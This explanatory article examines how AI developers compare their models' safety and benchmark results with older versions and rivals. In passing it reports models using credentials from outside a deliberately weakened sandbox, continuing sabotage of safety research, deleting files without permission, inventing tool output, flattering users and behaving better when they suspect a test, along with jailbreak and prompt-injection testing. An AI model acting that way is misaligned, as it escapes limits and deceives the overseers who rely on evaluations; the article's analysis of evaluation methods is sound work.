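In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. For one safety test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a model can reach. It then ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.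 The table compares this rate with those of four earlier models, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Comparator | Scenarios in which it went outside | Relative reduction with Mythos 5.2 | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% | 35.9 points |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 85% | 17.9 points |
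| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 39% | 2.0 points |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% | 0.2 points |

An organisation that still uses Mythos 5 would get the 92% reduction by upgrading to Mythos 5.2, but one choosing between Anthropic's two newest large models would get only a 6% reduction by picking Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5. Even the 6% is uncertain. If each model ran 1,800 scenarios once, 3.1% and 3.3% are about 56 and 59 scenarios, and the true rate for Mythos 5.2 could be from 35% lower to 35% higher than for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also already had most of the improvement over Mythos 5, and its system card is dated seven weeks before the one for Mythos 5.2.

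OpenAI launched GPT-5, a family of models, in August 2025. A table in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) pairs each model with the one it succeeded. The fast model, gpt-5-main, follows GPT-4o, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, follows o3. Fixing these pairs makes it harder for OpenAI to pick a weak comparator for each result. On a set of difficult conversations, gpt-5-thinking generally did as well as o3 or better, but gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o in several areas.

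OpenAI attributed three of those declines to chance. Two others, on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. OpenAI noted that o4-mini had a similar score on threatening hate speech, but o4-mini is the predecessor of a different GPT-5 model, so its score is little help in judging what changed for people who had been using GPT-4o. OpenAI also said its researchers had reviewed the sexual exploitation answers and found them to be of low severity, which is useful to know.

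Fixed pairs also do not always match what users experience. In ChatGPT, a router decides which GPT-5 model answers each question. The card includes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On those about violence, the unsafe answers were:

- GPT-4o 4.5%, gpt-5-main 5.2%
- o3 0.8%, gpt-5-thinking 0.1%

Within each pair, the models are close or the new one is better. But the rate of unsafe answers is 6.5 times as high for a prompt that moves from o3 to gpt-5-main, and 98% lower for a prompt that moves from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking. The overall effect on ChatGPT depends on how many prompts take each route.

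A company can reduce the problem by comparing a new model with more than one predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with both Opus 5, which it replaces, and the more powerful Mythos 5.1. In one test, Anthropic measured how well a variant with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A reader who saw only one of these comparisons would conclude that the danger had grown if the baseline was Opus 5, or shrunk if it was Mythos 5.1.

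### Which version of the old model

Developers often change a model without changing its name. "GPT-5" can therefore refer to several dated versions, which can differ as much as two models with different names.

OpenAI released versions of its fast GPT-5 model on 15 August and 3 October 2025, then replaced them with GPT-5.1 Instant in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares all three. The table shows how often each gave a disallowed answer in two sets of difficult conversations, one involving users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other involving users who may be unhealthily attached to ChatGPT.

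| Disallowed answers | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant gave 84% fewer disallowed answers about mental health than the August version of GPT-5, but about twice as many as the October version, which came only seven weeks later. Both results are comparisons with "GPT-5". OpenAI published both and described the change since October as a slight regression.

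OpenAI says it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones. That is usually the most relevant comparison, because the latest version is what users have until they switch. It also prevents a company from claiming the same improvement twice, once when it updates the old model and again when it releases the next one. The drawback, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the older model's figures may not match those published when it came out.

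The version of the earlier model used as the baseline can affect the result even if the model's training has not changed. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. It also changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, for the version that stayed in use. Early tests with real users later found that sycophancy was 69% lower with gpt-5-main than with the most recent GPT-4o for free users, and 75% lower for paying users. A comparison with the withdrawn version would probably have shown a larger reduction.

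The result can also depend on which version of the new model is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which outside testers gave models a half-finished task where an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the previous model, Opus 4.6. The risk relative to Opus 4.6 was therefore 4 for the early version and 2.3 for the later one.

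Comparing scores from two different system cards is riskier still, because the test may have changed along with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that policies, datasets and graders (the people or, more often, AI models that mark the answers) evolve, so readers should generally not compare its results with scores from earlier cards. Two GPT-5 addenda from autumn 2025 show how large the effect can be. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that the August version gave unsafe answers to between 3.3% and 7.4% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the topic. The November addendum reported a single figure of 31.7% for the same version on OpenAI's adaptation of the same academic test.

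GPT-5.1 Instant scored 2.4% in November. That looks like a modest improvement over the October figures for the August version, but within the November card it is a 92% reduction. A difference in the October figures can also disappear in the November ones. In October, the newer version of GPT-5 appeared to nearly halve disallowed answers to people who expressed an intention to harm themselves, from 12.6% to 6.7%. In November, both versions scored 10.7%.

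### Tests built from the old model's failures

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that its standard set of forbidden requests was no longer a useful test, because recent models handled them almost perfectly. To replace it, the company collected difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. This is a sensible way to find what still needs fixing, but it puts the existing models at a disadvantage when the company compares them with a new one.

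An invented example shows how large the disadvantage can be. Suppose two models are equally safe. Each has a weak spot consisting of 10% of all prompts, on which it fails half the time, and it fails 5% of the time on the rest:

(0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 9.5%

The two weak spots are unrelated. A developer now gives 10,000 prompts to the old model once and keeps those it fails. These will be about 500 of the 1,000 prompts in its weak spot and 450 of the other 9,000. The developer then runs both models on the 950 prompts:

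- Old model: (500 × 0.50) + (450 × 0.05) = 272.5 failures, or 28.7%
- New model: 950 × 0.095 = 90 failures, or 9.5%

The two models are equally safe, but the new one seems 67% safer because more than half of the selected prompts come from the old model's weak spot. For the new model, they are no harder than any others. If the developer counted all 950 prompts as failures for the old model instead of rerunning it, the new model would seem 90% safer. By that method, even the old model would seem 71% safer when rerun, because many of its original failures were due to chance and would not recur.

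The bias shrinks as the models' weak spots overlap, and vanishes if they are the same.

| Share of the old model's weak spot that is also weak for the new one | Old model's failures on retest | New model's failures | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated) | 28.7% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 28.7% | 18.0% | 37% |
| 100% | 28.7% | 28.7% | None |

A company is likely to train its successive models in similar ways, so they probably share many weaknesses, and the first row may be too pessimistic. But developers also train new models to correct the old ones' known failures, which reduces the overlap. Part of the gap between the models is then a real improvement on those kinds of prompt, though it may not extend to others.

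In an early study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in smaller language models. They started with four tests of reading and common sense, used each of 18 models in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, and then ran all 18 on the remaining questions. The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On one test, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. This suggests that the models shared many weaknesses. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on a test that it had been used to filter, and none ranked higher. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

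Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. A test built from a model's failures may likewise contain many cases in which the grader was wrong or the right answer was debatable. They advised evaluating a wide range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it. A system card goes against the second recommendation if it uses the old model both to select the prompts and as the baseline.

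OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult conversations it selects for testing do not represent average use. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it also says it expects GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower on a fixed set of jailbreaks, because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". The earlier models' scores are therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much safer Astra is, but Astra's high refusal rate is still informative.

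For that test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker (an AI model that writes jailbreaks) whose output it had not used to train Astra. This helps to rule out that Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on. The comparison with older models is still unfair, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat past GPT models. A second test in the card is fairer. Its attackers converse with each model and change tactics in response to its answers, so every model faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

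A result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, deserves more caution. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by 94%. But OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and its internal prompt injection tests also come from GPT-Red. Some of the 94% drop may reflect Astra's training against the same attacker that produced the tests.

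Anthropic describes nearly the same selection problem as the worked example. Some scenarios in its tests of Mythos Preview continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic notes that a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look better than it was. It expected any bias to favour a third model, Sonnet 4.6, because the sessions came from the other two.

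The comparison is much fairer when it draws on both models' failures. In the invented example, if the developer kept every prompt that either model failed on a first attempt, both would fail 18.6% of them on the next. Anthropic did something similar with coding sessions in which one of the two models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 whichever model the session came from, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the source. Although every session had originally led to a destructive act, each model acted destructively less than half the time when retested, the same kind of fall as in the worked example.

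Anthropic was less balanced in another test, which measured how often models invent the contents of missing files or the output of tools they do not have. It had filtered the prompts for cases in which Opus 4.6 tended to do this, and it states that the filtering raised Opus 4.6's rate. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the models tested. Because of the filtering, the result does not show how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview's lead over models not used in the filtering is easier to trust.

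### Three baselines for one update

A company can also use several baselines at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the October version of GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The announcement covers three topics and measures each in three ways. Clinicians compared the new version's answers with those of GPT-4o, the fast GPT-5 model's predecessor. OpenAI estimated how responses in real use had changed since the August version. It also scored the new version and the previous GPT-5 on an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The table converts the automated scores into reductions in failures.

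| Reduction in undesired responses | Clinicians, against GPT-4o | Real use, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 65% | 89% (73% to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 65% | 61% (23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | about 80% | 94% (50% to 3%) |

For psychosis and mania, OpenAI expressed the automated result as a rise in compliance from 27% to 92%. The same update can thus be reported as 39%, 65% or 89% better, and all three figures may be correct. They differ in the conversations and judges used, as well as in the baseline.

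The columns cannot be combined. If the first and last measured the same thing, the new version would have 61% of GPT-4o's failures and 11% of the August GPT-5's, so the August version would have had more than five times as many failures as GPT-4o. OpenAI reported no such increase, and a more likely explanation is that the automated test was especially difficult for the August version.

The October addendum gives some support to that explanation. It compares the August and October versions on 13 sets of difficult conversations, all of which OpenAI had built around its models' failures. On the 11 sets that already existed when the August version came out, the share of acceptable answers changed by between −0.8 and +12.5 percentage points. OpenAI created the other two sets, on mental health and emotional reliance, for the October update and ran them on the August version afterwards. The share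 rose by 65 and 47 points on these. The update was meant to improve those two areas, so much of the gain may be real. But the August version was also among the existing models when OpenAI gathered failures for the new sets, which may have lowered its scores, and the published figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

The 65% from real use does not depend on a selection of failures, so it is better evidence that the update helped. But OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably when events are this rare. For self-harm, OpenAI was also introducing other safeguards at the time, so the 65% there is not due to the new model alone.

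Of the three comparisons, only the clinicians' had people judge the answers. It involved 677 ratings for psychosis and mania, and clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases across the topics. However, GPT-4o was not the model the update replaced. Someone still using GPT-4o could rely on the 39%, but someone who had moved to GPT-5 in August needs the figure from real use.

For the next model, OpenAI reported early results from A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions over the same period. Such a test does not rely on selected prompts, and if the company assigns users at random, it is close to a randomised trial. Bad answers were so rare and the groups so small that most results were inconclusive. For mental health, the A/B test pointed to a slight improvement over the October version, whereas the difficult conversations had shown a regression.

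### Rerunning the old model

When a developer changes the tools, prompts, number of attempts, computing effort or grader in a test, it should rerun the old models instead of reusing their published scores. Anthropic did this for the image tests in the Mythos Preview card. It gave the models more tools and replaced the old grader, which had sometimes lowered scores by producing badly formatted marks, and then reran all the earlier models with both changes.

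In one of those tests, models answer questions about figures in biology papers. The test measures ability rather than safety, but it illustrates the problem that a rerun prevents.

| Correct answers | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 58.5% | 79.7% | 21.2 points |
| With tools | 75.1% | 89.0% | 13.9 points |

If Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview with tools to Opus 4.6 without tools, the difference would have been 30.5 points, and more than half of that would have been due to the tools.

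The software around a model can matter even more. Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up a piece of code, as one way to look for signs that they could automate AI research. With the standard software, the older model, Opus 4.6, achieved a 190-fold speed-up and the newer one, Mythos Preview, achieved a 399-fold speed-up. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, slightly more than Mythos Preview had with the standard software. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a weak setup for the old model exaggerates the increase in risk, and a weak setup for the new model hides it.

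Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally take in at once, so it reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores about three weeks after publication because of a misconfigured test.

Grading two models the same way can still favor one of them. Anthropic's new procedure let the grader see the reasoning a model had written before its answer. This made almost no difference, except that Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower on a test of reading charts. A careful developer would report the results under both procedures, since the size of the improvement depends on which one is used.

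### Counting the prompts on which two models differ

When two models answer the same prompts, researchers can compare them prompt by prompt, which is much more precise than comparing two overall rates. Suppose there are n prompts. Call b the number that only the old model fails and c the number that only the new model fails. The difference between the failure rates and its standard error are:

- Difference = (b − c) / n
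- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Prompts that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference in failure rates. Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the old model fails 100 and the new one fails 80, with 70 prompts failed by both. Then only the old model fails 30 prompts (b) and only the new model fails 10 (c). The difference is 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give an interval from −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero. The developer would need about four times as many prompts to get the same precision without pairing.

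Pairing helps most when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, the paired and unpaired intervals would be about equally wide. Calculating the paired interval requires b and c, the numbers of prompts on which only one model or only the other failed. Readers cannot work these out from the two overall rates, so a system card should give them or at least the paired interval.

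Even a paired analysis could not reliably distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. Their rates differ by about four scenarios out of 1,800. In the most favourable case, the models would have differed only in those four, with Opus 5.5 going outside the sandbox each time and Mythos 5.2 staying inside. A split of four to none would still happen by chance one time in eight.

Pairing does not correct a biased selection of prompts. In the example with 950 selected failures, a paired interval would exclude a difference of zero even though the two models are equally safe.

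### Models that notice the test

Rerunning an old model gives both models the same test, but one may be more likely to suspect that it is a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a more suspicious model will look safer. Suppose two models both leave the sandbox 20% of the time when they take a situation to be real, and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. If the old model is suspicious in 10% of scenarios and the new one in 90%, they will leave the sandbox 18.2% and 3.8% of the time overall. The new model will appear 79% safer, although both are equally likely to leave the sandbox in a situation they take to be real.

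Suspicion of being tested may have affected the sandbox figures. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. That is not evidence that suspicion caused the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Checking this would require separate rates for runs with and without voiced suspicion, and even then some suspicion may go unspoken.

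Anthropic tried to detect unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal workings, and found signs of it in about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural test. It had not used the method on earlier models, so the figure has no baseline and we can't tell from it whether the problem is growing.

### Publishing the regressions

If a company reported only the tests on which its new model did better, readers could not tell whether the model had improved broadly or only on those tests. Recent system cards include unfavourable comparisons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's alignment risk (the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions) is very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic describes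 Mythos 5.1 in its system card as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and as a coding and computer-use agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that test.

These admissions are good evidence against wholesale selection, but they can't show that a company has published every test it ran. Developers could help by listing the tests they have dropped since the previous card and explaining why, as OpenAI did when it retired two sets of prompt-injection tests that recent models had almost mastered.

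A series of small regressions can also add up. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi noticed that some of Mythos 5.2's harmlessness scores had slipped, but did not consider the drop large enough to worry about. Anthropic presents its argument about misalignment risk as a set of changes since the last model, and thezvi fears that the company will dismiss each small change and keep relying on old arguments after they have stopped being credible. But thezvi likes the format and accepts that frequent releases probably make it necessary.

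Small increases in failure rate can add up unnoticed when each model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose each new model fails 5% more often than the one before, a difference that most tests would be too small to detect. Each model's card could truthfully call it comparable to its predecessor, yet after ten releases the failure rate would be 63% higher.

A developer can guard against this by keeping one old version as a permanent second baseline, as tobacco researchers do with a reference cigarette, and testing it alongside each new model. The developer would have to preserve that exact version, including its system prompt and tools, and choose test prompts without regard to which models fail them. The old version would eventually become too weak to represent what people use, so the table should still include the new model's direct predecessor.

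## AI developers comparing their models with rivals' models

A developer can run its own old model under any conditions it likes, but it can usually reach a rival's model only through an interface the rival controls, and a thorough test can cost thousands of dollars. In launch announcements and system cards, developers therefore often rely on scores they did not measure. The two models in a comparison may have been given the same test under quite different conditions.

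### Where a rival's score comes from

In section 1.4 of the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, Anthropic writes that figures for other companies' models are "generally drawn from those developers' published results or public leaderboards". Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. For example, the card's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, comes from OpenAI. Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands, comes from a public leaderboard.

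One advantage of borrowing published figures is that OpenAI's engineers know how to get the best out of their own model and want it to look good, while a competitor has little reason to try hard. But a company can only borrow figures that someone has published, and 6 of the 14 rows in the card's summary of results have no figure for Sol.

The bigger problem is that scores in the same row of a table may come from different runs. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, shows how this can change a ranking.

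| Score on Terminal-Bench-Science | Anthropic's own runs | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 22.4% |

On the leaderboard, Sol is one point ahead of Fable 5. In its summary, Anthropic compared its own figure for Fable 5 with the leaderboard's figure for Sol, which put Fable 5 ahead by 2.3 points. Both leads are smaller than the standard error of about four points, so neither is strong evidence that one model is better. The new model scored 52.6%, far above both models' scores. Anthropic also gave the leaderboard's figure for Fable 5 elsewhere in the card, so readers can find the reversal.

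When a developer takes a rival's score from a leaderboard, it is good practice to give both its own measurement and the leaderboard's figure for its own model, because comparing them tests whether the borrowed score is usable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for its Opus 5 model, and the leaderboard lists 51.8%. The two setups evidently give similar results for that model, so the leaderboard's 37.3% for Sol is probably a fair comparator.

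A score copied from a rival's report can also contain the rival's mistakes. Two days after publishing its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and the effort setting for one test. A rival that had copied those details before then would have repeated the errors.

### GPT-4's old scores at the launch of Claude 3

The best-known dispute over borrowed scores dates from March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3. In Anthropic's table of results, its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests. For all but one test, the GPT-4 scores were for the version OpenAI had launched a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers who had optimised the prompts and worked examples had reported higher scores for the newer model.

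AI researcher Lawrence Chan compiled the available GPT-4 Turbo scores. According to The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude 3 lags behind GPT-4 Turbo*, GPT-4 Turbo outscored Claude 3 in every test for which both models had scores, sometimes by only a few percentage points.

Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for using the old GPT-4 in its comparison. As The Decoder explains, OpenAI had published results only for that version, so Anthropic used the official figures and disclosed that better ones existed. But a customer choosing a model that month could buy GPT-4 Turbo, and the table did little to help them choose. Anthropic could have tested GPT-4 Turbo itself.

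Chan's comparison was not fully matched either. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's scores came from prompts that engineers had tuned for that model, which may have exaggerated its lead. Nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score for GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which Opus had done especially well. The evidence therefore undermined Anthropic's apparent lead but did not quite prove that Opus was the weaker model.

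Developers now tend to choose more recent rivals. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it compared them with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 led on a long software-engineering test with 69.9%, against 65.5% for Astra and 61.2% for Gemini. Gemini led on a test of business workflows, with 53.9% against Fable's 51.4%. But even a carefully chosen rival can quickly go out of date. Anthropic used GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparator in its card of 1 September, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra the same month.

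### Settings that have to match

A fair comparison between two companies' models requires the same conditions for both, or at least conditions that suit each equally well. The table gives examples of what can happen when one setting changes. Most come from Anthropic's September card. The example about versions comes from thezvi, and the one about repeated attempts comes from *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026).

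| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | METR, an outside tester, received an early version of the Mythos 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the released one |
| System prompt | Fable 5's rate of appropriate responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm was 58% without a system prompt and 100% with the one from Anthropic's claude.ai app |
| Tools | Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on reading charts without tools and 86.2% with them |
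| Number of attempts | Over three runs, GPT-5.3 Instant gave inconsistent answers to up to 21% of prompts |
| Computing effort | Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% on a coding test at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort |
| Safeguards | On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards |
| Grader | On a test of research reports, changing the AI model that marks the answers can move scores by 10 to 25 points |

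Anthropic ran the self-harm conversations on four models, with and without the app's system prompt. Without it, Opus 5 came first with 69% and Fable 5 came last with 58%. With it, Fable 5 came first and Opus 5 tied for last with 90%. The margins of error on the scores without the prompt are as large as 14 points, so the original order may have been due to chance. The prompt raised every model's score by more than that, between 21 and 42 points. A company that tested its own model with its app's system prompt and a rival's model with none could therefore report a large safety advantage even if the two models were equally safe.

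Web search can have a similar effect. Encarnación and colleagues gave 401 prompts from two safety and bias tests to GPT-5.3 Instant, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which most testers use. With search off, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on both tests. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and reversed the ranking of ChatGPT and the API on one test. These differences arose within a single model, so the ranking of two companies' models could easily reverse if only one had search.

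Some graders penalise the answer style of one company's models. BenchCAD originally rejected answers in a certain format even when the shape was right. Anthropic noticed that this lowered the scores of models such as GPT-5.5 and changed the grading to accept the format. It also corrected the instructions, which had swapped all four camera positions. Both fixes are now in the public version of the test, but scores from before and after them are not comparable.

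Using the same settings for every model can make a comparison less fair. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because at higher settings it made unrequested changes, which count as failures on that test. Testing every model only at maximum effort would have understated what Fable 5.1 could do. It would be fairer to test each model at several effort levels and report the cost. On the coding test in the table, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort for $3.53 a task, while Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort for $5.69.

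### Finding out which model answered

The comparisons above depend on the model under test being the one that answers. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 did not always answer the prompts sent to it. Anthropic used classifiers, which are automatic filters, to check each prompt for risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the filters caught. Through the API, the tester received a refusal and could then send the prompt to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, one of the apps recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search for it.

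Outside testers differed in how they scored questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. On that basis, Fable 5 came first in the firm's index with 64.9 points, 3.5 more than Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on the hardest questions in GPQA, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

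Those two scores show roughly how often Opus 4.8 answered. Let f be the share of questions that Fable 5 refused, a be its accuracy on the rest, and b be Opus 4.8's accuracy on the refused questions.

- With Opus 4.8's answers: (1 − f) × a + f × b = 93.18%
- With refusals as failures: (1 − f) × a = 55.56%

Subtracting gives f × b = 37.62%. Neither accuracy can exceed 100%, so f must be between about 38% and 44%. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89%. Its safeguards caused the fall to 94th place, which does not mean that the underlying model was weak at science. The lower rank would still matter to a biologist whose software had no fallback.

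Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, compared every model on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus 4.8 stepping in. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. On all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 had stepped in, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%. Testers should publish both comparisons, because the first is more informative about the models and the second about what a customer gets.

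The size of the problem also depends on the unit counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, while Artificial Analysis saw a switch to the fallback model in about 8% of its tasks. Both figures can be right, since test questions include more advanced science than ordinary use does. In a later coding test of Fable 5.1, the fallback model handled less than 1% of the turns but was used in 72% of the runs.

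Fallback models also affect safety results. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse on several measures when other models could take over, because those models were less well aligned. In Anthropic's browser tests of prompt injection, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 worked against a fallback model, so testing the main model alone would have missed most of them.

### Safety tests between companies

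Developers run many of their safety tests in house, with prompts that outsiders never see, so they often have no existing rival score to compare with their own. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic instead ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

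Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of a joint evaluation with OpenAI in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They looked for behaviours including flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, and tested whether the models could undermine safety checks. They found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. This finding is more credible because it is unfavourable to Anthropic, which paid for the test.

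The results depended heavily on which of a rival's models a company chose. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Comparing Claude Opus 4 with GPT-4.1 would have made Anthropic look safer than OpenAI, but comparing it with o3 would not have.

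Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated situations and switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround a model. OpenAI also relaxed such safeguards for the exercise. Relaxing safeguards makes the models themselves easier to compare, but it disadvantages a company that relies heavily on filters outside the model to protect its users. In-house tests may also favour the company that wrote them, because it may have trained its own models to avoid the behaviours it tests for. The results were also soon out of date. On the day of publication, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that it had launched GPT-5 since the tests, and described it as substantially better on problems such as flattery.

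Anthropic has published its test of political even-handedness, which makes the test easier for others to check. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach 150 topics from opposing political sides, and a Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. When Anthropic introduced the test, it also used it to compare Claude with rivals' models. The September 2026 card covers only Claude models, but it shows how much such a comparison depends on the settings. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. With the app's system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 did about equally well. A three-point lead over a rival could therefore come from the system prompt alone.

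AI graders are known to prefer their own output, so a Claude grader might favour Claude. Rivals can check for this by running the published test with a different grader, but they would need to rerun it on every model because the test has also changed between cards.

### One test setup for every model

Outside organisations can avoid many of these problems by running every model themselves. Proximal, for example, ran a software-engineering test on several companies' models, and no developer chose the settings or the grader. It ran the models at maximum effort, with five attempts per task and its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, Opus 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32.

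A shared harness may suit one model better than another, including when a developer provides it. Anthropic emphasised in its launch text, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that rival models in a robotics test had used the same harness as Fable 5.2. That rules out one kind of mismatch, but the harness may still have worked especially well with Claude. For the Terminal-Bench figures, Claude models instead used Anthropic's coding software and Sol used OpenAI's. This compares complete products, which is more useful to a buyer but less informative about the models.

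Outside testers also depend on developers for access. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. Outside testers could not test Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Testing can also be expensive, and one full run of Artificial Analysis's index on Fable 5 cost $9,940. Most of these organisations measure what models can do, so their results are much less useful for comparing safety.

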